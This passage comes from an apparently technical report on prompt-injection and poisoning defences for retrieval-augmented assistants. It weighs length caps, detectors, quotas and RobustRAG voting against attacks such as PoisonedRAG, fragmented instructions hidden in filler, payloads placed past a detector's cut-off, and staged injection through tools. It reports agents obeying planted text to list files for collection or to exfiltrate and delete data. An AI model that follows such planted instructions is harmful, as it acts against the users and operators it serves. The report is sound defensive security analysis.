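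MINE itself works like a second, finer round of retrieval. It cuts the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters and looks for the set of spans that is most relevant to the question and also most alike. For a question with vector q and a set S whose average direction is s, it maximises

−½ log(1 − sim(q, s)²) − 0.4 × Var(S),

where the first term grows with relevance and Var(S) measures how far the spans lie from their average. Trying every set would take too long, so the program gives each span a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 steps, and keeps the spans with the largest. The planted text usually concerns something other than the question and drops out. No part of the program looks for attacks.

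A simpler version uses selection alone, keeping only the five spans most similar to the question. In the short contexts, this cut attack success on Llama-3.1-70B from 70% to 7.6%. It is in effect a very tight context budget filled by relevance, and it improves security far more than a file-size cap does in the company assistant. But the planted text in these attacks was unrelated to the question, whereas Chang and colleagues' document attacker tunes text to the question so that it gets retrieved.

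Phan and colleagues tested an attacker of this kind, who knew how MINE worked and planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document. Against this attack, longer contexts weakened almost every defence on Llama-3.1-70B, the only model tested. The attack's success rate rose from 4.8% to 23.2% against MINE, from 16% to 40% against the sandwich, and from 61% to 98% against the reminder. Part of MINE's decline may come from its settings, because it kept 5 spans of a short context and 40 of a long one, which gave the planted text more chances to be kept.

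### Fifteen files in a code repository

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that read many files while carrying out a task. They planted the same text in different places and counted only the runs in which the agent had read it. Across 15 files that belonged to the original code projects, GPT-5.4 followed the planted text slightly less often when the file was longer, but the correlation was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.34, p = 0.22).

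Fifteen files are too few to rule out an effect. A rank correlation from 15 cases must reach about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a rough 95% interval around −0.34 runs from −0.7 to +0.2. The result is therefore consistent with either a fairly strong protective effect of length or a weak harmful one.

The kind of file mattered more. When the planted text asked the agent to make a list of all files for later collection, GPT-5.4 complied in 86% of cases if the text was in the project's README and 30% if it was in a data file. The attack success rate also fell as the agent was given more programming tasks, from 23.8% with one task to 12.2% with two or three and 10.7% with four or five, though an agent with more tasks reads more text in total.

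### What could reconcile these results

The effect of length depends largely on whether an effective defence was active. Without one, attacks succeeded on 92% of abstracts in LongPIBench and in 70% to 87% of cases on the short contexts in MINE, so more text could hardly raise the success rate. With MetaSecAlign, attack success started at 0%, so the defence had plenty of room to weaken. The test on repository files had no separate defence. GPT-5.4's own training probably counts as one, since the model refused some planted requests outright in a related test, but the comparison by file length did not isolate the training's effect.

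How a defence works also seems to matter. MINE and INDIRECT-PIA remove text before it reaches the model, and both kept the success rate of the standard attacks near zero at either length. Filtering alone is not enough, since RAGDefender also filters first and became much weaker on Llama-3.1-70B. A reminder at the top of the prompt has to influence the model across all the text that follows, while the sandwich defence comes after the document and stays the same distance from the model's answer as the document grows. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-70B, where the reminder became much weaker and the sandwich did not, but it doesn't explain why the reminder held steady on Qwen3-30B.

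Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, dilution and position, and stress that their experiment can't separate the two. A 175-token payload makes up about 40% of the text when added to a 250-token abstract, but less than 2% when added to a 10,000-token paper. This dilution shrinks any signal that a defence averages over the whole input. Shah and colleagues propose a similar explanation for long jailbreaks, in which relevant text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. In LongPIBench, planted text usually worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than near the front. For code changes, the success rate was 53% when the text was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last.

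The context lengths also differ. MINE's long contexts have about 5,000 tokens, and MetaSecAlign may have failed only at greater lengths. More text doesn't always help the attacker. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one attack with added filler worked best at 8,000 tokens and less well at 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000.

An operator can't assume that a length that is safe with one defence is safe with another. They would need to test the same attack at several lengths, up to the system's maximum, on the model and defence they use.

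### How much of a document a detector reads

A detector is usually a small model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection, and small models have small input limits. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a study separate from LongPIBench, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors as their official model cards specify, with limits from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 lists a limit of 512 tokens and recommends that developers split longer text and scan the pieces. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields, a commercial service, listed limits of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and 10,000 in total for up to five documents, though these may have changed since.

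If the software truncates a detector's input, the detector never checks the rest of the document. With a 75,000-token handbook, a 512-token detector reads 0.7% of the text and a 2,048-token detector reads 2.7%. Both miss a payload halfway through the handbook, however obvious it is. If the language model reads the first T tokens of a document and the detector reads only the first D, the detector leaves T − D tokens of the model's input unchecked. An attacker therefore benefits from placing a payload after the detector's cut-off, but early enough for the model to read it.

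A length limit can close this gap if it applies to the text the model receives. In the company assistant, each 500-token chunk fits into a 512-token detector if both models count tokens in roughly the same way. The five chunks for a question come to about 10,000 characters of English, just within the Prompt Shields limit. The system can therefore inspect every retrieved passage in full, even when the original file is far too long for the detector. If the operator raised the chunk length to 800 tokens, the last 288 tokens of each chunk would need a second scan.

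A detector can read the whole text and still miss the payload. The training data for PIGuard, one of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study, included 53 of the 62 attack texts, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the records that an online shop's software returns to an agent, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those from its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on the same wording gave it no advantage once other text surrounded the attack. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs that resemble their training data, which is another reason to expect weaker detection in long documents.

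LongPIBench indicates how much defences can weaken on long documents. The table shows each detector's range across the four LongPIBench tasks when it received the whole document.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT; known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa; embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
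| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Each of the four detectors in the first two rows gave every document the same verdict, so its output could not distinguish attacks from clean documents. PIShield is the most usable because it never flagged a clean document, but it missed most of the attacks in emails.

### How false alarms add up

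Splitting a document lets a small detector read all of it. The usual rule is to flag the document if the detector flags any segment. With a false positive rate of p per segment and N independent segments, the chance of flagging a clean document is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, it has an 18% chance of raising a false alarm on a document with 20 segments and an 87% chance on one with 200. A clean 75,000-token handbook has 147 segments of 512 tokens, so the detector would have a 77% chance of flagging it.

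The operator can compensate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of payloads at a false positive rate of 1% per segment, and its scores for clean and hostile segments follow bell curves of equal width. The last two columns show the effect of holding the false positive rate to 1% per document.

| Segments | False alarms at 1% per segment | Rate per segment for 1% per document | Payloads still caught |
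|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.005% | 39% |

The payload is the same in every row. Only the amount of clean text the detector must scan increases, and avoiding false alarms on all of that text reduces its detections by more than half.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in DeFuse, their detector for payloads that wait for a later trigger, such as the user saying thanks. DeFuse scans text in windows, takes about a millisecond per document, and limited attack success to 3.0% at a 5% false positive rate. But it raises more false alarms on longer documents, so the researchers advise operators to set the threshold according to length.

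Segments of a real document are not fully independent. If a detector flags one paragraph of a legal contract, it will probably flag the next too, so false alarms cluster in fewer documents than the formula predicts. Liu's results allow a rough check. In one benchmark, each agent task involved an average of 3.5 harmless tool outputs, the pieces of text that an agent's tools return. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of these outputs. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one false alarm in 71% of tasks. The measured figure was 69.1%, so independence is a fair approximation for this detector. For Prompt Guard 1, the formula predicts 74% but the measured figure was 53.6%, so assuming independence is too pessimistic.

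False alarms adding up across segments can't alone explain Prompt Guard 2's poor results in LongPIBench. In Liu's tests, the model's two versions flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs. At that rate, splitting each clean document into 20 segments would produce a false alarm in 11% of documents, compared with 41% to 95% in LongPIBench. The two tests used different texts and settings, and the model seems to treat long papers and emails quite differently from short records.

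LongPIBench also tested segments of different sizes. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks but greatly increased false alarms. Larger segments had the opposite effect with most detectors, and no size gave a good balance for any of them. Very small segments can also split a payload across a boundary. Overlapping the segments prevents this but adds more segments to scan.

A file-size cap reduces the chance of a false alarm by limiting N. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per segment, a plain-text file under a 100 KB cap has at most 49 segments and a 39% chance of a false alarm. Under a 10 KB cap, it has at most five segments and a 5% chance. The company assistant can get the same 5% without a cap by scanning only the five chunks it retrieves for each question. It can also drop a flagged chunk instead of the whole document, so the employee loses only one passage to a false alarm, though that passage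 may contain the answer.

### Where a length bound supports a guarantee

Researchers normally judge detectors by testing them, but an attacker can write something the tests did not include. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a method with a proof that holds provided the attack is not too long. It addresses jailbreaks in which the attacker adds a string to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter.

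Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt and runs the filter on what is left. It does this for every deletion the attack could require, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker adds at most d tokens, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the original request. If the filter flags that request as harmful, the method rejects the prompt whatever the added tokens were. Its detection rate on attacked requests is therefore at least as high as the filter's rate on unmodified ones.

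The cost is the number of versions to check. For a prompt of n tokens, including the unaltered prompt, it is

- d + 1 if the added string can only come at the end,
- 1 + dn − d(d − 1)/2 if it is one block in any position,
- the sum of C(n, i) for i from 0 to d if the added tokens can be scattered, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n.

| Prompt length | 20 tokens at the end | Block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Up to 3 scattered tokens |
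|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21 | 4,811 | 2.6 million |
| 500 | 21 | 9,811 | 21 million |
| 2,500 | 21 | 49,811 | 2.6 billion |

With 20 scattered tokens in a 500-token prompt, the number of versions is about 3 × 10³⁵, which no computer could check.

A prompt length limit can enforce the assumption about d. In the company's 500-token box, an attacker with a 20-token request can add at most 480 tokens. Checking every block up to that size takes 125,041 checks, or about 21 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. If the company halves the limit to 250 tokens, the attacker can add only 230, and the number of checks falls to about a quarter, 31,166, which takes about five minutes. If the added text can only come at the end, halving the limit reduces the checks from 481 to 231, which would take about two seconds.

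The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request so that the filter no longer detects it. Checking each version also creates another chance of flagging an innocent prompt, and the checks overlap so heavily that the formula for independent segments doesn't apply. The method also doesn't carry over to planted documents, because the attacker's addition contains the harmful part, and deleting it leaves a harmless travel policy with nothing for the filter to flag.

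Adversarial training offers a weaker kind of assurance. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to refuse, but long attack strings are expensive to generate. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how long the training attacks need to be. In their theory, the error under attack depends on the ratio

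√M_test / M_train,

where M_train is the attack length in training and M_test the length the attacker uses. To keep the ratio constant when attackers quadruple the length of their strings, developers only have to double the length used in training.

This helps the defender but makes a cap less valuable. Halving the maximum attack length from 500 tokens to 250 lowers the ratio by only 29%, and the developers could get the same reduction by making their training strings 41% longer.

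The proof covers a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt, and "length" there means the number of examples the attacker has altered. The evidence for real language models comes from experiments on open models, where attacks with machine-generated suffixes succeeded more often as the ratio rose. The theory also concerns only the length of the attack. When a 175-token payload moves from an abstract to a full paper, M_test stays at 175, so the theory predicts no change, but MetaSecAlign went from resisting every attack in abstracts to resisting none in full papers.

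## Splitting an attack across files and steps

A cap on file size does not limit how many files a person uploads. With a cap of S, an attacker can split content across n files and add up to n × S to the store.

Suppose the company lowers its cap from 10 MB to 2 KB, which is about 500 tokens or one chunk. A single file can then take only one of the five retrieved places. But an attacker can upload five such files, all written for the same question, and fill all five places with the same 2,500 tokens as before. With s tokens per file, chunks of c tokens and k places, the most that hostile files can put in the prompt is

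k × min(s, c).

A cap of 100 tokens per file would reduce this to 500 tokens. The attacker's files would still fill every place, each with room for a 90-token payload like the one Chang and colleagues planted.

A 2 KB cap would force the owner of a thirty-page travel policy to split it into dozens of files. Once staff routinely upload that many files, five more from an attacker won't stand out.

### PoisonedRAG: five short passages for each question

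The best-known attack of this kind poisons the corpus with false facts instead of instructions. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then plants five short passages that lead the system to give that answer. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model.

Each passage has to rank among the top k for the question (the retrieval condition) and make the model give the wrong answer when it reads that passage alone (the generation condition). A copy of the question meets the first condition but contains no answer, while a well-written false report may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two parts, one for each condition. In the simpler version of the attack, the first part is the question and the second is a false text of about 30 words written by GPT-4. A program checks that the text produces the wrong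 answer and requests a new one if it doesn't. Getting a working text took one to three attempts on average.

The researchers tested 100 questions on each of three collections. They set k = 5 and used PaLM 2, a Google model, to write the answers. The table shows the results for each part on two of the collections.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: share of the five places taken | Natural Questions: attack success | MS MARCO: share of the five places taken | MS MARCO: attack success |
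|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| False passage alone | 48% | 69% | 36% | 57% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 89% | 91% |

On the third collection, HotpotQA, the false passages ranked high enough to be retrieved without the question, and both versions succeeded at least 99% of the time. The three collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. In a test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, success was 94% to 100%, so the larger store gave no protection. Results on seven other models, including GPT-4, ranged from 88% to 98%. These models are all old now, but the attack contains no instruction for a model to refuse.

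With a nine-word question, each passage has about 39 words, or roughly 50 tokens and 200 characters. A 1 KB file cap would easily admit it. Zou and colleagues also varied the length of the false part and found that the length made little difference.

At this length, using several files even helps the attacker. If one small file held all five passages, about 250 tokens in total, the company assistant would store them as one chunk and place it in the prompt once. In five separate files, the same text becomes five chunks and can take all five places.

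The number of passages mattered much more than their length. The attack's success rate rose as the attacker planted more passages, then levelled off at five, the number the system retrieves. When some of those five were genuine, the model sometimes followed them instead. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each hostile passage differently.

### When one passage is enough

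*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG is less practical than its results suggest because it works only if the false passages outnumber those with the correct answer. If false passages always had to be in the majority, an operator could stop false facts by keeping any one contributor's passages in the minority.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed one hostile passage among nine from Google searches. On questions about recent news, a passage of false facts produced the attacker's answer in 80% of cases with Mistral-7B and 76% with Llama 2, both small open models. On Natural Questions, which covers more general knowledge, the rates were 37% and 38%.

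The objection therefore seems too strong, though being outnumbered appears to weaken the attack on some questions. The models' own knowledge may explain part of the difference. Without retrieval, Mistral answered 30% of the general questions correctly but only 8% of the news questions, so it had less knowledge to counter a false report of recent events.

An attacker who plants an instruction has less need to control a majority of the passages, because the instruction is to disregard the others. In the same test, one instruction among ten passages succeeded in 66% to 97% of cases across the two models and both sets of questions. Chang and colleagues likewise used a single poisoned email, which competed with many genuine emails on the same subject. Limiting an attacker to one file or one retrieved chunk is therefore a weak defence against planted instructions if the model reads all the passages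 together.

### An instruction in pieces

An attacker can also split one instruction across several passages. *Divide and Inject* tests whether AI agents put such an instruction back together. Its attack uses two fragments and a cue that tells the agent to find them and act on them together. One fragment might name an action and the other its target. The researchers placed these pieces among long harmless filler in emails, code repositories and Slack messages that the agent read during an ordinary task.

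Researchers tested 81 combinations of task and attack goal on each of seven models. The goals were to send out private data, delete something or damage somebody's reputation. For each combination, a program could run the agent up to 129 times, rewording the pieces of the instruction after each failure. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the fragmented attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar search using a complete instruction without filler. Without rewording, a fragmented attack succeeded in only 5.1% of cases. An attacker who supplies documents but can't test them on a copy of the system would probably succeed in far fewer than 61.4% of cases.

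With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack success rate was 91.4% on Gemma 4 31B, 65.4% on GPT-5.1 and 8.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Dividing the instruction and adding filler raised the rate from 9.9% to 71.6% on Qwen 3.6 27B but made almost no difference on GPT-4.1.

The researchers then separated the effects of dividing the instruction and adding filler on the four models with the largest gains.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
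|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0% | 75.3% |

Fragments never worked without filler, while the complete instruction worked slightly less well with it. This makes the attack one of the few that depend on long input. But a cap would have to be tight to stop it, because the attack already succeeded 54.1% of the time with 2,000 tokens of filler, the shortest nonzero length tested. That much filler would fit in the 2,500 tokens that the company assistant retrieves.

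Average success across the seven models then rose to 56.4% at 4,000 tokens and 61.4% at 8,000, before falling to 60.8% at 16,000. The researchers give no cause for the peak, which may be due to chance. The drop after it amounts to three cases out of 567, and when they repeated the search on four of the models, results at 8,000 tokens varied by up to about four percentage points.

The average also combines opposite trends, so 8,000 tokens isn't the most dangerous length for every system. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 had 13 fewer successes, while four of the other six models had more. In Slack, the success rate rose at every step, from 40.2% to 60.3%, but in the code repositories it fell after 8,000 tokens.

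The test most relevant to a per-item limit put the two fragments in separate tool outputs, as if they came from separate files. The attack still succeeded in 40.7% of cases with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, the range across models was even wider here, from no successes on GPT-5.6 Luna to 96.3% on Ministral 3 14B. The researchers also repeated each fragment three times and added a short opening note that encouraged the agent to combine information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of separating the fragments.

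A detector that scans one file at a time may find nothing wrong with either fragment. But to attack the company assistant, the attacker would need both fragments and the cue to reach the model for the same question. If the three are in separate files, each file needs text that gets it retrieved, and together they take three of the five places. The agents in the experiment opened the emails and messages through their tools rather than finding them by vector similarity, so the success rates probably overstate the danger to a system like the company's.

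### A short text that fetches a longer one

An attacker who has room for only one short text can use it to make the model look up a second text that holds the rest of the attack. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of indirect prompt injection, described this staged injection. A web address or an unusual search term can take as few as 10 or 20 tokens, so the first text can stay short however long the second is.

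The attack works only if the model is allowed to use a tool that brings in more text, such as a web search, a browser or another search of the store. Text the model reads must be able to trigger that tool without the user's approval. The tool must also reach a place where the attacker can put text, and its output must return to the model.

The company assistant lacks the second of these permissions. It runs one search, determined by the employee's question, before the model reads anything. If the model could search the store again, the second text would already have to be in the store, so the file-size cap and the chunk length would apply to it. If the model could open web pages, the second text would bypass the upload check, and only a limit on the browser's output would restrict its length.

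The Cline demonstration used a similar division, with a short title that made the agent install a program from elsewhere.

### Quotas and limits per source

A quota limits the total one contributor can upload, however they divide it. A token quota has to be large enough for legitimate uploads. A quota of 90,000 tokens, enough for the travel policy even if its pages are unusually dense, would also hold about 1,800 passages of 50 tokens. At five passages per question, an attacker could target 360 questions. The quota therefore limits how many questions one person can poison but doesn't protect any particular question.

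A quota on the number of files can be more restrictive. If each person may upload four files a month, an attacker can't fill five places with five small files at once. But they can put several chunks in one larger file, or wait a month to upload the fifth file, because the first four remain in the store.

The operator can instead limit the number of chunks from one source when it assembles the prompt. If each contributor may fill at most j places, an attacker with a accounts can fill at most

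min(k, a × j)

of them. With j = 1, an attacker with one account gets one of the five places, whether they have uploaded one file or a thousand. The limit has to apply to the contributor, since a limit per file gives the attacker another place for every file.

A per-contributor limit works best where the operator knows who the contributors are. A company can tie uploads to staff accounts, but anyone can submit several product reviews or support tickets under different names. An attacker who edits a colleague's document may use up the colleague's limit instead of their own.

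A limit of one chunk per contributor can leave answers incomplete when a question needs several parts of one document. An employee who asks about hotel costs abroad may need the general rule, the table of allowances and an exception, all from the travel policy, and the limit would exclude two of the three. If the personnel department uploads every policy from a single account, the limit would also exclude its other policies and let in less reliable sources instead. The company could exempt that account if it trusts everyone with access to it.

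### Why a smaller context budget can help the attacker

A smaller context budget restricts attacks that need a lot of text, such as many-shot jailbreaking, but PoisonedRAG depends on the share of retrieved passages that are false. If the company cut its budget from five passages to three, the attacker would need only two false passages for a majority and three to fill the budget.

Zou and colleagues tested a defence that retrieves more passages than the attacker planted. The attack succeeded less often as k, the number of passages retrieved, grew beyond five. At k = 50, only about 10% of the retrieved passages were false, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. It succeeded more often when the attacker planted more passages.

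For the company assistant, k = 50 would mean 25,000 tokens per question instead of 2,500, which would cost more and give an attacker room for long inputs. It may also weaken other defences, as MetaSecAlign's failure on full-length papers suggests.

### RobustRAG: reading the passages separately

A larger k is more useful if the passages can't influence how the model reads one another. RobustRAG, a defence from Xiang and colleagues, asks the model the same question separately for each retrieved passage, then aggregates the answers. A hostile passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from that passage. Isolation should also prevent the model from joining two fragments of an instruction that are in different passages.

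For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote across the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls k′ of them. These displace the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages, leaving 10 − k′. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. If the correct answer leads by more than k′ votes among the remaining genuine passages, no hostile text can change the result.

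For example, six of nine genuine passages might support one answer, one might support another, and two might give no answer. The lead is five votes, so a single hostile passage can't overturn it, even if the attacker knows the whole system and puts anything they like in that passage. An attacker who alters a genuine passage instead of adding one can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so the lead among the original ten must be more than 2k′.

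The guarantee has a hard limit. Even if all k − k′ genuine passages agree, their lead exceeds k′ only when

k′ < k / 2.

The system can therefore withstand at most four hostile passages out of ten, or two out of five. In the tests with ten passages, the guarantee no longer held once the attacker controlled five.

Votes don't work directly for written answers, because "150 euros" and "the limit is €150" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, then asks the model to write a final answer from them without seeing the passages. With the settings for short questions, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of the ten answers.

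Suppose the attacker's passage gives a hotel allowance of €900. If no genuine passage mentions that figure, it appears only once and the system drops it. But if one genuine passage still gives last year's €120, the attacker can repeat €120 and get it past the threshold. To certify an answer, a separate program lists every combination of words the attacker could add or leave out in this way, runs the model on each, and takes the worst result. If the attacker could influence more than 15 words, there are too many combinations to check, and the program gives no guarantee.

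Another version combines the answers one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across all passages. One hostile passage can raise any token's total by at most 1, which again limits its influence.

### What the guarantee costs

The table shows results for Llama 2 with ten passages, using votes for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. The last column gives the accuracy that Xiang and colleagues could prove against any single hostile passage.

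| Task | Without defence or attack | RobustRAG without attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Short answers lost little accuracy, but biographies lost almost ten points because a list of frequent words leaves out details that appear in only one source. The guaranteed figures are low because they count only the questions for which a proof exists. RobustRAG did much better against the attacks the researchers ran, cutting the success of planted instructions on Llama 2 from 97% to 12% on the news questions.

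On Mistral-7B, combining the answers token by token reduced accuracy on the short news questions from 69% to 62%. Reading the passages in groups of three removed this loss but weakened the guarantee, because ten passages make only four groups and one hostile passage can spoil a whole group. In a separate timing test with Mistral, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as the ordinary system. The increase was less than tenfold because each call contained only one passage.

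### Why the number of passages matters and file size does not

In the vote, a hostile passage counts once whether it has 50 tokens or 500. The proof needs a limit on k′ but none on length. A file-size cap can supply that limit only together with a quota on files. If one person may upload n files of s tokens each, and chunks have c tokens without overlap, that person can supply at most

n × ⌈s / c⌉

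chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 5, the vote can withstand at most two hostile chunks. To stay within that number through upload limits alone, the company would have to allow each person only two files of 2 KB, or one of 4 KB, for as long as the files remain in the store. A limit of two retrieved chunks per contributor achieves the same against an attacker with one account, and staff can go on uploading 10 MB files.

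The condition that several passages contain the answer is harder for the company to meet. Xiang and colleagues used web searches, where many sites report the same fact, but the company's hotel allowance may appear in only one chunk of the travel policy. One false passage then ties the vote, and counting can't determine which of the two is right. If the other eight retrieved passages produce answers that don't mention the allowance, the keyword version could even drop the correct figure because it appears only once. RobustRAG also wasn't designed for questions whose answer combines several passages, such as a general rule and its exception.

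The guarantee covers only the text of the final answer. If the model can send emails or run commands while it reads a passage, one hostile passage may trigger an action before the vote. The operator would have to switch those tools off until the system has combined the answers.

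## What limits cost legitimate users, and what other controls achieve

Length and size limits don't stop attacks that fit within them, but they can keep an employee's entire document out of the system. The effect on the employee depends on the task and on whether the system rejects the file, truncates it or requires someone to split it.

### Losses by task

Working documents can be long. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) put the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm into one prompt of about 248,000 tokens. The manuals averaged roughly 83,000 tokens each, or 330 KB of plain text. A 100 KB cap on extracted text would reject a manual of that length, and the assistant would have no source for a question about the robot's emergency stop.

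When a user asks about a manual that was rejected and so is not in the store, the assistant should say that it has no source, but some models invent an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on a similar task, using questions about things that did not exist in the documents supplied. With a 32,000-token context and the most favourable settings for each model, the best model invented an answer 1.2% of the time and the median model about 25%.

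Truncation harms summaries most, because a summary should draw on the whole document. If the system keeps only the first 60 pages of a 90-page contract, the summary can seem complete but omit the schedules and termination terms. Retrieval can cause the same problem without truncation. In his forum post about survey documents, Singh complained that the service used only a small part of the text, even for collections of 20 to 50 records, so it couldn't produce a meaningful summary.

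Splitting a file by hand keeps all the text but separates passages that depend on each other. A clause in part three of a contract may rely on a definition in part one, and a chunk headed "Section 14" no longer shows which contract it belongs to. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured a related loss using questions that each concerned one of 11 research papers and identified it only by its first author or a few words of its title. When models received three retrieved paragraphs, restoring the title, abstract and section structure around them raised the scores of four models out of five by 0.04 to 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale and lowered the fifth's by 0.04. With only 38 answerable questions, these differences amount to a few answers each, but they suggest that anyone who splits a file should repeat its title and date in every part.

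A prompt length limit mainly affects people who paste material into the prompt. The company assistant's 2,000-character limit allows about 350 words, which is plenty for a question but too few for a long email thread. The employee can attach the thread as a file if the product allows it. Otherwise, they have to decide which messages to leave out before they know which ones matter.

### How much text a 95th-percentile cap rejects

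If an operator sets the cap at the 95th percentile of existing file lengths, it rejects one file in twenty. Those are the longest files, so they hold more than a twentieth of the text.

File lengths often follow a skewed distribution, with many short files and a few very long ones. The 609 news articles in one of Banerjee and colleagues' collections average about 2,000 tokens, while the machine manuals are some 40 times as long. Suppose the company's store contains both kinds of document, and the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of all text that lies in the longest 5% of files is then

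1 − Φ(1.645 − σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An operator can estimate σ by dividing the 95th percentile by the median, since under this assumption the ratio equals exp(1.645σ).

| 95th percentile divided by median | σ | Text in rejected files | Text lost if the system truncates instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 5.2 | 1.0 | 26% | 10% |
| 11.8 | 1.5 | 44% | 25% |

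With the values in the last row, a store of 1,000 files with a median of 3,000 tokens has a cap of about 35,000 tokens, or 140 KB of plain text. The cap rejects 50 files, which contain 4.1 million of the store's 9.2 million tokens. One of them is the thirty-page travel policy, which has at least 45,000 tokens.

The share of questions affected could be larger or smaller than 44%. Staff may ask about the travel policy every day and never open an 80,000-token archive of old meeting notes. Before setting a cap, the company could check which files supplied the chunks for last month's answers and count how many exceed the proposed limit.

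Truncation appears less disruptive to legitimate users in the table because it keeps the first 35,000 tokens of each long file, but employees are less likely to notice that the rest is missing.

### Length as a detector

A system can also flag long prompts for a closer check. Early jailbreaks gave some reason to do this. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other public sites in 2022 and 2023 and found that they were longer on average than ordinary prompts from the same sites. Many of the jailbreaks described an elaborate persona for the model to adopt. Newer test attacks are often far shorter, such as the injected instructions of 16 to 19 words in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*.

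Prompt length is a poor way to detect attacks if the lengths of attacks and ordinary prompts overlap, even when their averages differ greatly. Suppose ordinary prompts have a median length of 100 tokens and attacks have a median of 400, with σ = 1 for both, and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

| Flag prompts longer than | Ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Attacks among flagged prompts |
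|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 24% | 76% | 1 in 320 |
| 500 tokens | 5.4% | 41% | 1 in 130 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.1% | 18% | 1 in 60 |

With a threshold of 500 tokens, the system misses most attacks, and reviewers read about 130 flagged prompts for every attack they find. The other prompts come from employees who pasted an error log or explained their problem carefully.

This example already favours the defender because it assumes that attackers ignore the threshold. If they cut their prompts to a quarter of the original length, the two distributions coincide, and flagging by length works no better than flagging at random. HackAPrompt's winning team cut that much, from about 950 tokens to 227, just to gain points. Ordinary users have no such incentive to shorten long questions, so over time a growing share of the flagged prompts would be legitimate.

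Length says even less about a planted document. A 175-token payload adds 0.2% to a 75,000-token handbook, much less than a routine revision would.

### When less text gives better answers

Some limits help the users they restrict. A model may answer more accurately when it receives fewer irrelevant passages, so a context budget could improve quality as well as cut costs.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer prompts reduce accuracy even when the model can find the relevant facts. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. They first checked that the model could still find the facts by asking it to recite them word for word. With multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 correctly, yet its accuracy at solving them fell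 by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was only white space, but the drop varied widely. On the same kind of problem, 30,000 tokens of white space lowered Claude 3.5's accuracy by 68 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only one. Asking GPT-4o to copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that shorter text recovered some of the lost accuracy, with gains of up to 4% on a separate benchmark.

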